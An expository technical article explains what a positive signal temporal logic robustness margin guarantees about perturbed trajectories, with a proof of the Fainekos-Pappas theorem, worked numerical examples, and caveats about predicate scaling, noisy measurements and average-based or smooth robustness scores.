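# What a positive signal temporal logic robustness margin guarantees about perturbed trajectories

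## Signals, temporal formulas and the robustness value

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating how a system's measured quantities must behave over time. A requirement in STL might be that a temperature stays below a limit for an hour, or that a robot reaches its charger within five minutes. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced the language in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, and later authors added a score, the robustness value ρ, for how well a run of the system meets a requirement. A positive ρ means that the run meets the requirement, and a larger ρ means that it does so by a wider margin.

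When one run passes a safety requirement with room to spare, an engineer knows the result for that run. It is harder to determine what the result implies about runs that nobody has tried, such as those with a slightly different starting point, a heavier load, a gust of wind, or a controller that errs a little.

Computing ρ for one recorded run takes time proportional to the number of samples, but proving that every behaviour of a system satisfies an STL formula is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, as Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) explain in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Engineers therefore test, and because a pass or fail alone is weak evidence, they have reason to want more from each run. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2006), one of the papers that founded the subject, notes that when a system is sensitive to its initial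 conditions or parameters, a true-or-false verdict on one trajectory may not support any further conclusion.

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives an example of two signals that a yes/no verdict does not distinguish. The requirement is that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals satisfy it, but one barely does, and a little bounded noise is enough to make it fail.

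### Signals, trajectories and the running example

A signal is a function from time to real-valued states or measurements. Time may be continuous, as for a voltage, or may advance in steps, as in most simulations. The value at each time may be a single number or a vector. A signal can come from any source, including a sensor log, a simulation or a hand-drawn curve.

A trajectory is a signal that a particular system produces, and four inputs determine it. The dynamics determine the next state from the current state and action. The initial state is where the run begins. The policy chooses an action from the current state or observation. The disturbances are outside influences on the system during the run, such as wind or an underwater current. *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* (Verhagen, Lindemann and Tumova, 2024) includes all four when it writes the states a system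 may occupy at time t as Φ_f(t; X₀, K, D), where f is the dynamics, X₀ the possible initial states, K the controller, or policy, and D the possible disturbances. Other notations leave some inputs implicit. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) writes a trajectory as ξ_d(x₀), which shows the disturbance d and the initial state x₀ and takes the dynamics as fixed.

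The system and its policy act on each other and together form the closed loop. In robotics the policy is now often a neural network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists common complaints about such policies: they are hard to interpret, they generalise poorly to unfamiliar settings, and adversarial inputs can fool them. The survey also finds reward functions and demonstrations inadequate for defining complex tasks that extend over time, which is one reason to write requirements in a language like STL.

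One small system will serve as an example throughout. Its state is a single number x, its action a single number u, and its dynamics are

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t).

With no action, the state grows by a fifth at every step. The policy u = −0.7x gives the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so the state halves at every step. The run starts at x(0) = 1 with no disturbances, so the trajectory is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The requirement is "always |x| at most 2 for 20 steps", which covers every time from t = 0 to t = 20.

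### Predicates and formulas

The basic test in an STL formula is a predicate, which depends on the state at one moment only. It has the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a real-valued function of the state x. For |x| ≤ 2, a natural choice is h(x) = 2 − |x|. This h equals 1 at x = 1, where the predicate is true, and −1 at x = 3, where it is false.

Operators build longer formulas out of predicates. "Not", "and" and "or" have their usual meaning. "Always", "eventually" and "until" have a time window [a, b], measured from the time t at which the formula is evaluated. The table shows when each kind of formula is true and gives its rule for ρ. The rules are essentially those in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026).

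| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | both are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time from t+a to t+b | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times t′ |
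| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time from t+a to t+b | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times t′ |
| φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ₁ is true at every time from t to t′ | maximum over t′ of min( ρ(φ₂, t′), minimum of ρ(φ₁, t″) over t″ from t to t′ ) |

A signal satisfies a formula when the formula is true at time 0, and ρ written without a time means the value at time 0. In continuous time, the minimum and maximum over a window become an infimum and a supremum.

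Temporal operators can be nested. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* gives a circuit requirement that |x| always stays below 6 and that, whenever a trigger rises, |x| drops below 1 within 600 time units and remains there for at least 300. The second condition has the form "always, if the trigger rises, then eventually[0,600] always[0,300] |x| < 1". To score the part after "then", one finds the smallest value of 1 − |x| over the 300 units following each moment in the 600-unit window, then takes the largest of these minimums.

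Bartocci and colleagues treat "eventually" as false unless the event happens before the signal ends, but "always" as true if no violation has occurred by then. A simulation that stopped after 10 steps without a violation would therefore satisfy "always |x| at most 2 for 20 steps". Definitions of "until" also differ on whether φ₁ must still hold at the instant when φ₂ becomes true. The table includes that instant, but Fainekos and Pappas leave it out.

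Fainekos and Pappas used metric temporal logic (MTL), which has the same timed operators as STL and differs mainly in how one writes the basic propositions. In MTL, a proposition is a name such as p, and a separate map assigns to each name the set of states where it is true.

### From true and false to a number

The rules for ρ come from ordinary true/false logic written as arithmetic. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler (2010) code true as +1 and false as −1. "Not" is then a change of sign, "and" is a minimum, "or" is a maximum, and the timed operators are minima and maxima over their windows. To obtain ρ, one keeps these operations and replaces the +1 or −1 of each atomic predicate with the number h(x(t)). The robustness of a conjunction is therefore the lower of its parts' values, and the robustness of an "always" formula is the lowest value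 its subformula takes in the window.

Some of the rules follow from the others. "Always φ" means the same as "not eventually not φ", so its value is minus the maximum of −ρ(φ, t′), which equals the minimum of ρ(φ, t′). The rule for "or" follows from the rule for "and" in the same way.

Fainekos and Pappas use signed distance for the bottom layer. If S is the set of states where a proposition is true, the signed distance of a state inside S is its distance to the nearest state outside, and that of a state outside S is minus its distance to S. In the running example, S is the interval from −2 to 2. A state x inside the interval is 2 − |x| from the nearer end, and a state outside it is |x| − 2 away, which negates to 2 − |x|. So h(x) = 2 − |x| is the signed distance. STL itself allows any h with the right sign, and if h is not a distance, ρ need not be one either.

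The value for the running example can now be worked out line by line.

| t | x(t) | u(t) = −0.7 x(t) | h(x(t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.175 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.0875 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −0.04375 | 1.9375 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | −0.021875 | 1.96875 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | about 0.000001 | about −0.0000007 | about 1.999999 |

Each new state is 1.2 times the old one plus the action. For example, the state at t = 2 is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.25. The formula's operator is "always", so ρ is the smallest entry in the last column, which is 2 − 1 = 1 at t = 0.

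A positive robustness value is called a margin. The margin here is 1, and it depends only on the first moment. A signal that stayed at 1 for all 20 steps would have the same margin, and so would one that alternated between 1 and −1, although neither settles down as the example trajectory does. With the policy switched off (u = 0), the state grows as 1.2^t. It passes 2 at step 4 and reaches about 38.3 at step 20, so ρ is about −36.3. A negative value also reflects the worst moment, here step 20, rather than the first violation.

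For the same trajectory, the requirement "eventually |x| at most 0.1 within 5 steps" uses h(x) = 0.1 − |x|. The values of h from t = 0 to t = 5 are −0.9, −0.4, −0.15, −0.025, 0.0375 and 0.06875. "Eventually" takes the largest of these, so ρ = 0.06875. Joining this requirement to the original one by "and" takes the smaller of their margins, 1 and 0.06875, so the combined margin is 0.06875 and the original requirement no longer affects it.

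The margin of an "until" formula depends on whether the first condition must still hold at the instant t′ when the second one does. For the formula "x at least 0.1 until x at most 0.3, within 5 steps", suppose first that it must. At t′ = 2 the state is 0.25, so the second condition scores 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 and the first condition's lowest score up to then is 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. The candidate takes the smaller score, 0.05. At t′ = 3 the state is 0.125, so the second condition scores 0.175, but the first falls to 0.025, and the candidate scores 0.025. Every other candidate is negative, so the largest score is ρ = 0.05. If the first condition need not hold at t′ itself, t′ = 3 scores 0.15 and becomes the best candidate, which triples the margin for the same trajectory. A reported margin for an "until" formula therefore means little unless the reader knows which convention was used.

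Fainekos and Pappas prove that a signal satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, the signal may do either. For example, at x = 2 the test "|x| at most 2" is true and the test "|x| less than 2" is false, but the signed distance is zero for both because the two sets have the same boundary. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfaction by convention.

### The distance between two signals

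Verhagen and colleagues offer a plain gloss on ρ: if one can displace a trajectory by 1 metre and it still satisfies the specification, then ρ = 1. Moving a whole trajectory sideways is only one way of changing it, however, and a gust or a modelling error will rarely be so orderly. The sup distance compares any two signals s and s′ over the same times. It is the largest gap between them at any single time,

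d(s, s′) = sup over t of ‖s(t) − s′(t)‖,

where sup, the supremum, is simply the maximum when there are finitely many times, and the double bars measure distance between states.

Adding 0.4 to every value of the example trajectory produces a signal at sup distance 0.4 from it. Adding 0.4 only at step 7 gives the same distance, because the sup distance is the largest gap at any step. A delay also changes the signal's values at each step. If the trajectory starts to fall one step later, its values are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and its sup distance from the original is 0.5, the gap at step 1. For a signal with a steep jump, a tiny delay can produce a gap as large as the jump.

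*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) considers a family of distances, most of which integrate the gap between trajectories over time, with the sup distance as the limiting case. A spike that lasts a thousandth of a second adds little to an integral. But if the spike takes x to 3, it still violates "always |x| at most 2", and the sup distance records its full height. With signed-distance predicates, ρ and the sup distance also share the units of the state, such as metres for a position, and the theorem of Fainekos and Pappas compares them directly.

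## What the theorem says and why it is true

If a signal x has a nonzero robustness value ρ(x), every signal whose sup distance from x is less than |ρ(x)| has the same verdict as x. For example, if ρ(x) = 0.5, every signal that stays inside the tube of radius 0.5 around x satisfies the formula, whatever produced that signal, and if ρ(x) = −0.5, every signal in that tube violates it. The result requires each predicate's score to be a signed distance, as 2 − |x| is for "|x| at most 2"; other scores need a correction.

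*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* introduced the idea in 2006 for finite sequences of time-stamped states. In 2009, Fainekos and Pappas extended it to continuous time and to signals of unlimited duration, and noted that their proofs work for any ordered set of times. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2022) restates the result for STL and for discrete-time signals whose value at each step is a vector of n real numbers.

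### The robustness degree

Let L(φ) be the set of all signals that satisfy a formula φ, and L(not φ) the set of all signals that violate it. The distance from a signal x to a set A of signals, written dist(x, A), is the infimum of the sup distances from x to the members of A. Fainekos and Pappas define the robustness degree D(x) as

D(x) = dist(x, L(not φ)) if x satisfies φ,

D(x) = −dist(x, L(φ)) if x violates φ.

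By definition, no signal with the opposite verdict lies closer to x than |D(x)|, so every signal closer than that has the same verdict as x. |D(x)| is the radius of the largest tube around x with this property. Lindemann and colleagues interpret |D(x)| as the amount of noise that can be added to a signal before its verdict changes.

One can find D by hand in a small case. Fainekos and Pappas take signals with only two samples, (x₀, x₁), and the requirement "x in [1, 2] until x in [0, 1)", where [0, 1) includes 0 but not 1. Under their version of "until", which leaves out the final instant, a signal satisfies the requirement if x₀ is in [0, 1), or if x₀ is in [1, 2] and x₁ is in [0, 1). The signal (1.7, 1.3) meets neither condition. The smallest change that would satisfy the requirement is lowering the second value to just under 1, so D = −0.3. The signal (1, 0.5) satisfies the requirement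 with D = 0.5, because the second value must rise to 1 or fall below 0 before the requirement fails.

The same method becomes unwieldy for longer signals. It requires listing every possible pattern of true and false predicates over time, keeping the patterns that satisfy the formula, and turning each into a region of signals. Even the running example, with one predicate and 21 time steps, has 2²¹ = 2,097,152 patterns to check. Fainekos and Pappas see little practical use in the construction, and they say that in continuous time one cannot compute L(φ) or write it down analytically. *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013), which extends STL with formulas that store a value and compare it with later ones, gives the same reason for not defining robustness as the true distance.

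The robustness value ρ is much cheaper to compute. The central result of the 2009 paper, Theorem 13, places it between two of the distances that are hard to compute:

−dist(x, L(φ)) ≤ ρ(x) ≤ dist(x, L(not φ)).

If x satisfies φ, its distance to L(φ) is zero, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ ρ(x) ≤ D(x). If x violates φ, it reduces to D(x) ≤ ρ(x) ≤ 0. In both cases |ρ(x)| is at most |D(x)|, so the tube of radius |ρ(x)| fits inside the largest tube. Therefore either all signals in it satisfy φ or all violate it, which is the paper's Corollary 14. The paper writes the robustness value in double brackets, calls it the "robustness estimate", and uses ρ for the sup distance.

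Lindemann and colleagues compute ρ for six paths of a hospital robot that must make deliveries in two regions and keep out of two others. A path that cuts through a forbidden region has ρ = −0.15, a path that only just avoids the region has ρ = 0.01, and the remaining four have ρ = 0.25. Five paths pass. The theorem guarantees that the four with ρ = 0.25 still pass after a displacement of 0.1, but it doesn't guarantee this for the path with ρ = 0.01.

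### The proof

For signals in Rⁿ there is a short proof, which goes through a stronger statement: the robustness values of two signals never differ by more than the signals' sup distance,

|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) proved the half of this result that limits how far robustness can fall, and Qin and colleagues wrote out both directions. Das and colleagues use the same kind of induction, starting with predicates and working up through the operators.

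Suppose a predicate is true on a set S, and two states a and b both lie in S. Let z be the boundary state nearest to a, so that the depth of a is ‖a − z‖. The depth of b is its distance to the outside of S, which is at most ‖b − z‖ and therefore at most ‖b − a‖ + ‖a − z‖. So the depth of b exceeds the depth of a by at most ‖a − b‖. Swapping a and b gives the reverse bound, so the two depths differ by at most ‖a − b‖. The argument is the same when both states lie outside S.

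If a lies in S and b lies outside, the line segment from a to b crosses the boundary at some state w. The signed distance of a is at most ‖a − w‖, and that of b is at least −‖w − b‖. They therefore differ by at most ‖a − w‖ + ‖w − b‖, which equals ‖a − b‖ because w is on the segment. So in every case, the signed distance changes by no more than the distance moved. At each time t, the states x(t) and y(t) are at most d(x, y) apart, so the claim holds for predicates at every time.

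The proof for the operators uses the fact that if the matching entries of two lists of numbers differ by at most δ, then so do the lists' minima. If m is the smallest entry of the second list, every entry of the first list is at least m − δ, so the first list's minimum is too. Exchanging the lists gives the bound in the other direction. For example, the matching entries of (3, 5, 9) and (4, 4, 10) differ by 1, and so do the minima, 3 and 4. The same reasoning covers maxima, and also infima and suprema, since it does not depend on the length of the list.

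"Not" reverses the sign of both robustness values, which does not change the gap between them. "And" and "or" take the minimum and maximum of two values, while "always" and "eventually" do so over a time window that is the same for both signals. "Until" takes a minimum for each candidate time, then the maximum over those times. None of these steps can widen the gap beyond d(x, y), however deeply the operators are nested.

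The last step is a second induction, which shows that a formula is true when ρ is positive and false when ρ is negative. If a minimum is positive, every part is positive and hence true. If it is negative, at least one part is negative and hence false. For a maximum, a positive value means that at least one part is true, and a negative value means that all parts are false.

Now let x have a margin, and let y be closer to x than that margin. Then

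ρ(y) ≥ ρ(x) − d(x, y) > 0,

so y satisfies the formula. Theorem 13 follows as well. A signal y that violates the formula has ρ(y) ≤ 0, so d(x, y) must be at least ρ(x). Since this holds for every violating signal, ρ(x) is at most the distance from x to the whole set of them, which is the right-hand inequality. Applying the same argument to "not φ" gives the left-hand one.

The displayed inequality also shows that y keeps a margin of at least ρ(x) − d(x, y). If the original margin is 1 and a perturbation displaces the signal by 0.3, at least 0.7 remains, and after a further displacement of 0.3, at least 0.4 remains. Cleaveland and colleagues add that only deviations within the formula's time span matter. The circuit condition "eventually[0,600] always[0,300] |x| < 1" depends only on the next 900 time units of the signal, so later deviations don't affect it.

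Fainekos and Pappas instead prove their theorem by comparing distances between sets of signals. Their proof applies to any space with a notion of distance, including spaces with no straight lines between states. The guarantee about the verdict still holds in those spaces, but the rule for the remaining margin can fail. For example, suppose a switch has two positions, on and off, at distance 1. The signed distance for the predicate "on" is 1 when the switch is on and −1 when it is off, so flipping the switch moves the state by 1 but changes the score by 2.

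### The running example

The trajectory 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on has ρ = 1 for the requirement "|x| is always at most 2 for 20 steps". The table shows what happens to four altered versions of it.

| Change to the trajectory | Sup distance | Lower bound on ρ | Actual ρ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.9 at every step | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | satisfied |
| Subtract 0.9 at every step | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 1.1 | satisfied |
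| Add 1.5 at step 0 only | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | violated |
| Add 1.5 at step 10 only | 1.5 | −0.5 | about 0.5 | satisfied |

The first two signals are inside the radius of 1, so the theorem guarantees that they satisfy the formula. Adding 0.9 raises the first state from 1 to 1.9 and uses nine tenths of the margin. Subtracting 0.9 moves the first state away from the limit, and ρ increases slightly.

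The other two signals are outside the radius, so the theorem does not cover them. A push of 1.5 at step 0 takes the state to 2.5 and violates the requirement. The same push at step 10 does not, because the state has by then shrunk to about 0.001 and is almost 2 units from a violation. The tube has the same radius at every time, set by the moment when the state is closest to a violation. A margin of 1 therefore means that no displacement smaller than 1 can cause a violation, but a larger displacement does not necessarily cause one.

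### Displacements equal to the margin, and ρ = 0

The theorem covers signals at a distance less than |ρ(x)|, and its conclusion can fail at a distance of exactly |ρ(x)|. Raising the first state of the example trajectory from 1 to 2 gives a signal at distance 1 with ρ = 0. This signal satisfies "always |x| at most 2" but violates "always |x| less than 2". The original trajectory has margin 1 for both requirements, so a theorem that included distance 1 would wrongly guarantee that the new signal satisfies the second.

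When ρ is zero, the tube has no width and the theorem gives no information, even about the original signal. Recent papers handle this case differently. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) equates satisfaction with ρ ≥ 0, *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) equates it with ρ > 0, and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive. Only the third reading is right for every formula, because a signal with ρ = 0 can either satisfy or violate the formula, as the raised trajectory shows.

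A signal can have ρ = 0 without ever reaching the edge of a predicate's set. Fainekos and Pappas mention the signal e^(−t), which falls towards zero but never reaches it. The requirement "eventually x at most 0", with no deadline, is false for this signal. But the scores −e^(−t) get arbitrarily close to zero, so their supremum is 0 and ρ = 0.

A robustness of exactly zero is rare in a log of noisy measurements, so the convention for that case seldom matters. It matters more in planning, because a planner that accepts any signal with ρ ≥ 0 may return one that lies exactly on a limit, where the slightest disturbance could violate the requirement.

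### Where ρ understates the distance

A positive ρ is only a lower bound on how far a signal must move to violate the requirement, so a signal with a small ρ may still be far from violating it. Fainekos and Pappas show this with a signal that is always 0 and the requirement "always (x in (−1, 2) or x in (−2, 1))". The value 0 is 1 away from the nearest endpoint of each interval, so both sides of the "or" score 1 and ρ = 1. But the union of the intervals is (−2, 2), so the signal has to move by 2 before it breaks the requirement, and the robustness degree is 2.

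A displacement makes an "or" false only if it makes both parts false at once. Moving right from 0 to 1 takes the signal out of (−2, 1) but leaves it well inside (−1, 2), and it must reach 2 to be outside both. The robustness value uses only the larger of the distances needed to leave each interval separately, and the distance needed to leave both can be greater than either. The proof by Fainekos and Pappas changes from an equality to an inequality at this step, because the distance to the intersection of two sets is at least the larger of the distances to each and may be more.

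The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. For the requirement "x in (−0.01, 10) or x in (−10, 0.01)", the constant signal 0 has ρ = 0.01, although it must move by 10 before the requirement fails. The shortfall comes from the wording, since "x in (−10, 10)" accepts exactly the same signals but gives ρ = 10. The robustness degree is the same for both versions because it depends only on which signals satisfy the formula.

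In a more extreme case, ρ is zero even though the formula cannot fail. Every number is at least 0 or at most 0, so every signal satisfies "always (x at least 0 or x at most 0)" and the robustness degree is infinite. But if the signal stays at 0, both halves of the "or" give ρ = 0, so ρ = 0 for the whole formula. The same problem could arise for a robot on the line where two permitted rooms join. The requirement "in room A or in room B" has ρ = 0 there, even if the nearest wall is metres away.

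The two-sample signal (1, 0.5) is a less obvious instance. Its degree for "x in [1, 2] until x in [0, 1)" is 0.5, but ρ = 0 because its first value lies on the boundary between the two intervals. Both conditions therefore score 0 at the first sample. The second condition scores 0.5 at the second sample, but using that sample to satisfy the formula also requires the first condition to hold at the first sample, so the minimum is again 0. A small change in the first value could change which condition it meets, but the requirement would still be satisfied.

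Fainekos and Pappas trace the shortfall to four sources: an "or" between predicates, an "or" between longer subformulas, parts of a formula that are always true, and the supremum inside "until". "Eventually" is a special case of "until", so it can cause a shortfall too.

"And" and "always" cause no gap between ρ and the robustness degree. A conjunction fails if any one part fails, so its distance to failure is the smallest of its parts' distances, which is what the minimum computes. Proposition 19 in the 2009 paper states that if a formula contains only "and", "always" and predicates (possibly negated), and the signal satisfies it, then ρ equals the robustness degree. Many safety requirements have this form, including the one in the running example. The margin of 1 there is the true distance to failure, since a first state of 2.0001 would violate the requirement.

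A symmetric result holds for violated formulas that contain only "or", "eventually" and predicates. For the formula "eventually |x| at most 0.1 within 3 steps", the example trajectory's smallest |x| is 0.125, at step 3, so ρ = 0.1 − 0.125 = −0.025. Lowering that state by 0.025 satisfies the formula, and no smaller change does.

The two quantities can also agree outside these classes. With a deadline of 5 steps, the trajectory satisfies the same "eventually" requirement with ρ = 0.06875. Violating the requirement means pushing the states at both step 4 and step 5 above 0.1, which takes displacements of 0.0375 and 0.06875. These displacements can be chosen independently because they occur at different times, and the sup distance is the larger of the two. The degree is therefore also 0.06875.

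### Noisy recordings

The theorem applies most directly to imperfect measurements. Suppose every recorded value is within e of the true one. The recorded and true signals are then at most e apart in sup distance, so their robustness values differ by at most e. If the recorded signal's ρ is above e, the true signal satisfies the formula. If it is below −e, the true signal violates the formula. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't determine whether the true signal satisfies it. This applies only to errors in the record, because errors in the readings a policy acts on change the run itself.

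Suppose a temperature must stay at or below 80 °C for an hour and the thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 °C. If the highest reading is 78.8 °C, the recorded margin is 1.2 °C, and the true margin at the moments of measurement is at least 0.7 °C. A highest reading of 79.7 °C would not show whether the temperature stayed within the limit, because the margin of 0.3 °C is smaller than the possible error. A reading of 80.6 °C would prove a violation.

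For a state with several components, e must bound the error of the whole state, using the same distance measure as the predicates. If a robot's position is off by up to 3 cm in x and 4 cm in y, the straight-line error can reach 5 cm, so the recorded margin must exceed 5 cm.

A log also leaves gaps between readings, and much of the 2009 paper deals with them. In the thermometer example, if the temperature at any moment is within 0.4 °C of its value at the nearest reading, then the true temperature throughout the hour is within 0.9 °C of the nearest reading, and the recorded margin of 1.2 °C is still enough. Formulas with "eventually" and "until" are harder to handle because an event may fall between two samples or just outside its window. For these, Fainekos and Pappas also tighten the time windows and require samples close enough together that no window falls between them.

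Clock errors need separate treatment because the sup distance compares values at the same instant. If the temperature changes by at most 0.05 °C per second and the time stamps are off by up to 2 seconds, the clock error adds at most 0.1 °C to e. Qin and colleagues give a more general bound using the Skorokhod metric, which allows time to be stretched or squeezed slightly before values are compared. For signals that change at a rate of at most K, robustness values differ by at most (1 + K) times the Skorokhod distance.

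Some errors have no upper limit e. If the error in each reading follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that at least one error in 21 readings reaches 1 in size is about 1.8%. Over many repeated recordings, at most about 1.8% would therefore have both a recorded margin of at least 1 and a true violation. Over 10,000 readings, an error of that size is almost certain to occur, so this argument no longer gives a useful conclusion from a margin of 1.

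## When a robustness score is a distance

The proof of the theorem uses two properties of ρ: its sign matches the verdict, and its values for two signals differ by no more than the sup distance between them. Many published scores are called robustness, and some lack one of these properties. A reported robustness of 0.5 may therefore mean that the signal can move by 0.5 without changing the verdict, that it can move by only 0.005, or just that it passed. The meaning depends on how the predicates are scaled, which rules combine them and how often the signal was sampled. Even a score that is a true radius guarantees the verdict only for small enough changes in value, and a delay may cause a large change.

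### The scale of the predicates

An STL predicate can be written with any function h that is non-negative exactly where the predicate holds, and Donzé and Maler use the value of h as the predicate's score. In the running example, we could replace 2 − |x| with 10(2 − |x|). Both functions are non-negative on the same states, so the requirement means the same thing. The factor of 10 raises the trajectory's score from 1 to 10, but the radius is still 1.

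The Lipschitz constant of h gives the correction. A function h has Lipschitz constant L if |h(a) − h(b)| is at most L‖a − b‖ for all states a and b, which means that L bounds its steepness. Minima and maxima cannot enlarge a difference, so

|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ L d(x, y),

a property that Das and colleagues prove for STL in continuous time. If x has margin ρ, every signal closer to x than ρ/L therefore satisfies the formula. For 10(2 − |x|), L is 10 and the radius is 10/10 = 1.

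Linear predicates often need this correction. *NL2SpaTiaL* (2025), which translates instructions for robot manipulation into formulas, gives the predicate aᵀs ≥ b the score aᵀs − b, where s is the state and a is a vector of weights. The Lipschitz constant of this score is ‖a‖, the length of a. For example, the predicate 3x + 4y ≥ 10 scores 10 at the point (4, 2). The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the point is 10/5 = 2 away from the boundary. Fainekos and Pappas divide by ‖a‖ in their formula for the distance to a half-space, so their score is already a distance.

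With a curved function, ρ/L can be smaller than the true radius. The predicate 4 − x² ≥ 0 again describes the interval from −2 to 2. At x = 1 its robustness is 3, and its slope on the interval is at most 4 in magnitude, so ρ/L is 0.75, although the nearest violation is 1 away. x² has no Lipschitz constant over the whole line because its slope grows without bound, but L only has to hold on the states that the perturbed signals can reach, which here all lie inside the interval.

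Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. The cube root of 2 − |x| has the right sign everywhere, but it becomes infinitely steep at |x| = 2. At x = 1.999 its value is 0.1, which is a hundred times the distance of 0.001 to the boundary.

When a formula contains several predicates, dividing ρ by the largest of their Lipschitz constants gives a valid radius, but it may be much smaller than the true distance to violation. For example, the requirement "10(2 − |x|) ≥ 0 and x + 3 ≥ 0" has scores of 10 and 4 at x = 1, so ρ = 4. Dividing by the larger constant, 10, gives a radius of 0.4. Dividing each predicate by its own constant first gives scores of 1 and 4, and therefore a radius of 1, which is the true distance.

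When requirements use different units, the robustness score also depends on which units are chosen. Suppose a car must stay at least 5 m from a wall and drive no faster than 15 m/s, and at its worst moment it is 8 m away and moving at 13 m/s. The requirements score 3 and 2, so ρ = 2 and the speed limit is the critical requirement. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead, the limit is 54 and the car's speed is 46.8, so the speed requirement scores 7.2. Then ρ = 3 and the distance requirement is critical, although the car's motion is the same.

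Treating either number as a distance requires a way to compare metres with metres per second. One sensible choice is to scale each quantity by the error the engineer expects. If position errors are typically about 1 m and speed errors about 0.5 m/s, each of these can count as one unit, and the distance between two states can be the larger of the two differences in these units. The scores are then 3 and 4, so ρ = 3. The car meets both requirements as long as its position is off by less than 3 m and its speed by less than 1.5 m/s.

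The same choice is less visible when states are normalised. If software rescales altitudes of 0 to 10,000 m and speeds of 0 to 250 m/s to the range from −1 to 1, one unit equals 5,000 m of altitude or 125 m/s of speed. A margin of 0.02 then covers altitude errors below 100 m and speed errors below 2.5 m/s, if the distance between states is again the larger of the two differences. If the rescaling uses the minimum and maximum of a data set, adding data can change how many metres the same margin covers.

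### Averages and smooth approximations

The standard ρ depends on a single critical moment, which is inconvenient for an optimiser. Improving the signal at any other moment leaves ρ unchanged, so the optimiser gets no indication of which way to go. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the minima and maxima with averages, so that every moment counts. They rescale signals to the range from −1 to 1 and give the predicate s ≥ π, where π is a threshold, the score (s − π)/2. For an "always" formula whose N scores η₁, …, η_N are all positive, their score is

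η = ((1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)⋯(1 + η_N))^(1/N) − 1.

If any of the scores is zero or negative, η is instead the sum of the negative scores divided by N.

Mehdipour and colleagues prove that η and ρ always have the same sign, but their theorem does not relate the magnitudes. They also write that η, the new score, gives a better margin against disturbances. However, two ten-step signals show that η is not a radius for the requirement "always s ≥ 0".

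| Signal | ρ with h(s) = s | Average-based score η | Smallest drop that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 at every step | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 for nine steps, then 0.01 | 0.01 | about 0.44 | 0.01 |

The second signal has more than four times the average-based score of the first, but it tolerates only a twentieth of the displacement that the first does. Lowering its last value by 0.02 violates the requirement, and η drops from about 0.44 to −0.0005. If the last value were a millionth instead of 0.01, η would still be about 0.44, so no fixed constant L makes η/L a safe radius.

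A positive η for a plain "eventually" formula is a valid radius in the rescaled units, though often a very small one. If at least one score in the window is positive, η is the sum of the positive scores divided by N, so it cannot exceed the largest score. For example, a signal that is 1 at one of ten steps and −1 at the others has η = 0.05 for "eventually s ≥ 0", while the true radius is 1.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta's *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the score to continuous time by replacing sums and products with integrals. The paper proves the same agreement of signs and states that the score is smooth except on the boundaries of satisfaction, where the jump in the example occurs. It also notes that an earlier average for discrete signals lacked the agreement of signs, so its users had to add constraints to guarantee a correct result.

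Smooth approximations have a different weakness. They keep the minimum and maximum but round off their corners, so that an optimiser can compute gradients. A common choice for m numbers is

smooth max = (1/β) ln(e^(βa₁) + ⋯ + e^(βa_m)),

smooth min = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βa₁) + ⋯ + e^(−βa_m)),

where a larger β gives a closer approximation. The smooth maximum lies above the true maximum by at most ln(m)/β, and the smooth minimum lies below the true minimum by at most the same amount.

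Suppose an "eventually" formula has five scores, all equal to −0.1, so the signal violates the formula. With β = 10, the smooth maximum is nevertheless positive, at −0.1 + ln(5)/10, or about 0.06. With β = 100, the error shrinks to 0.016 and the score is negative. Mehdipour and colleagues note that, in general, a positive smooth score guarantees satisfaction only above a threshold.

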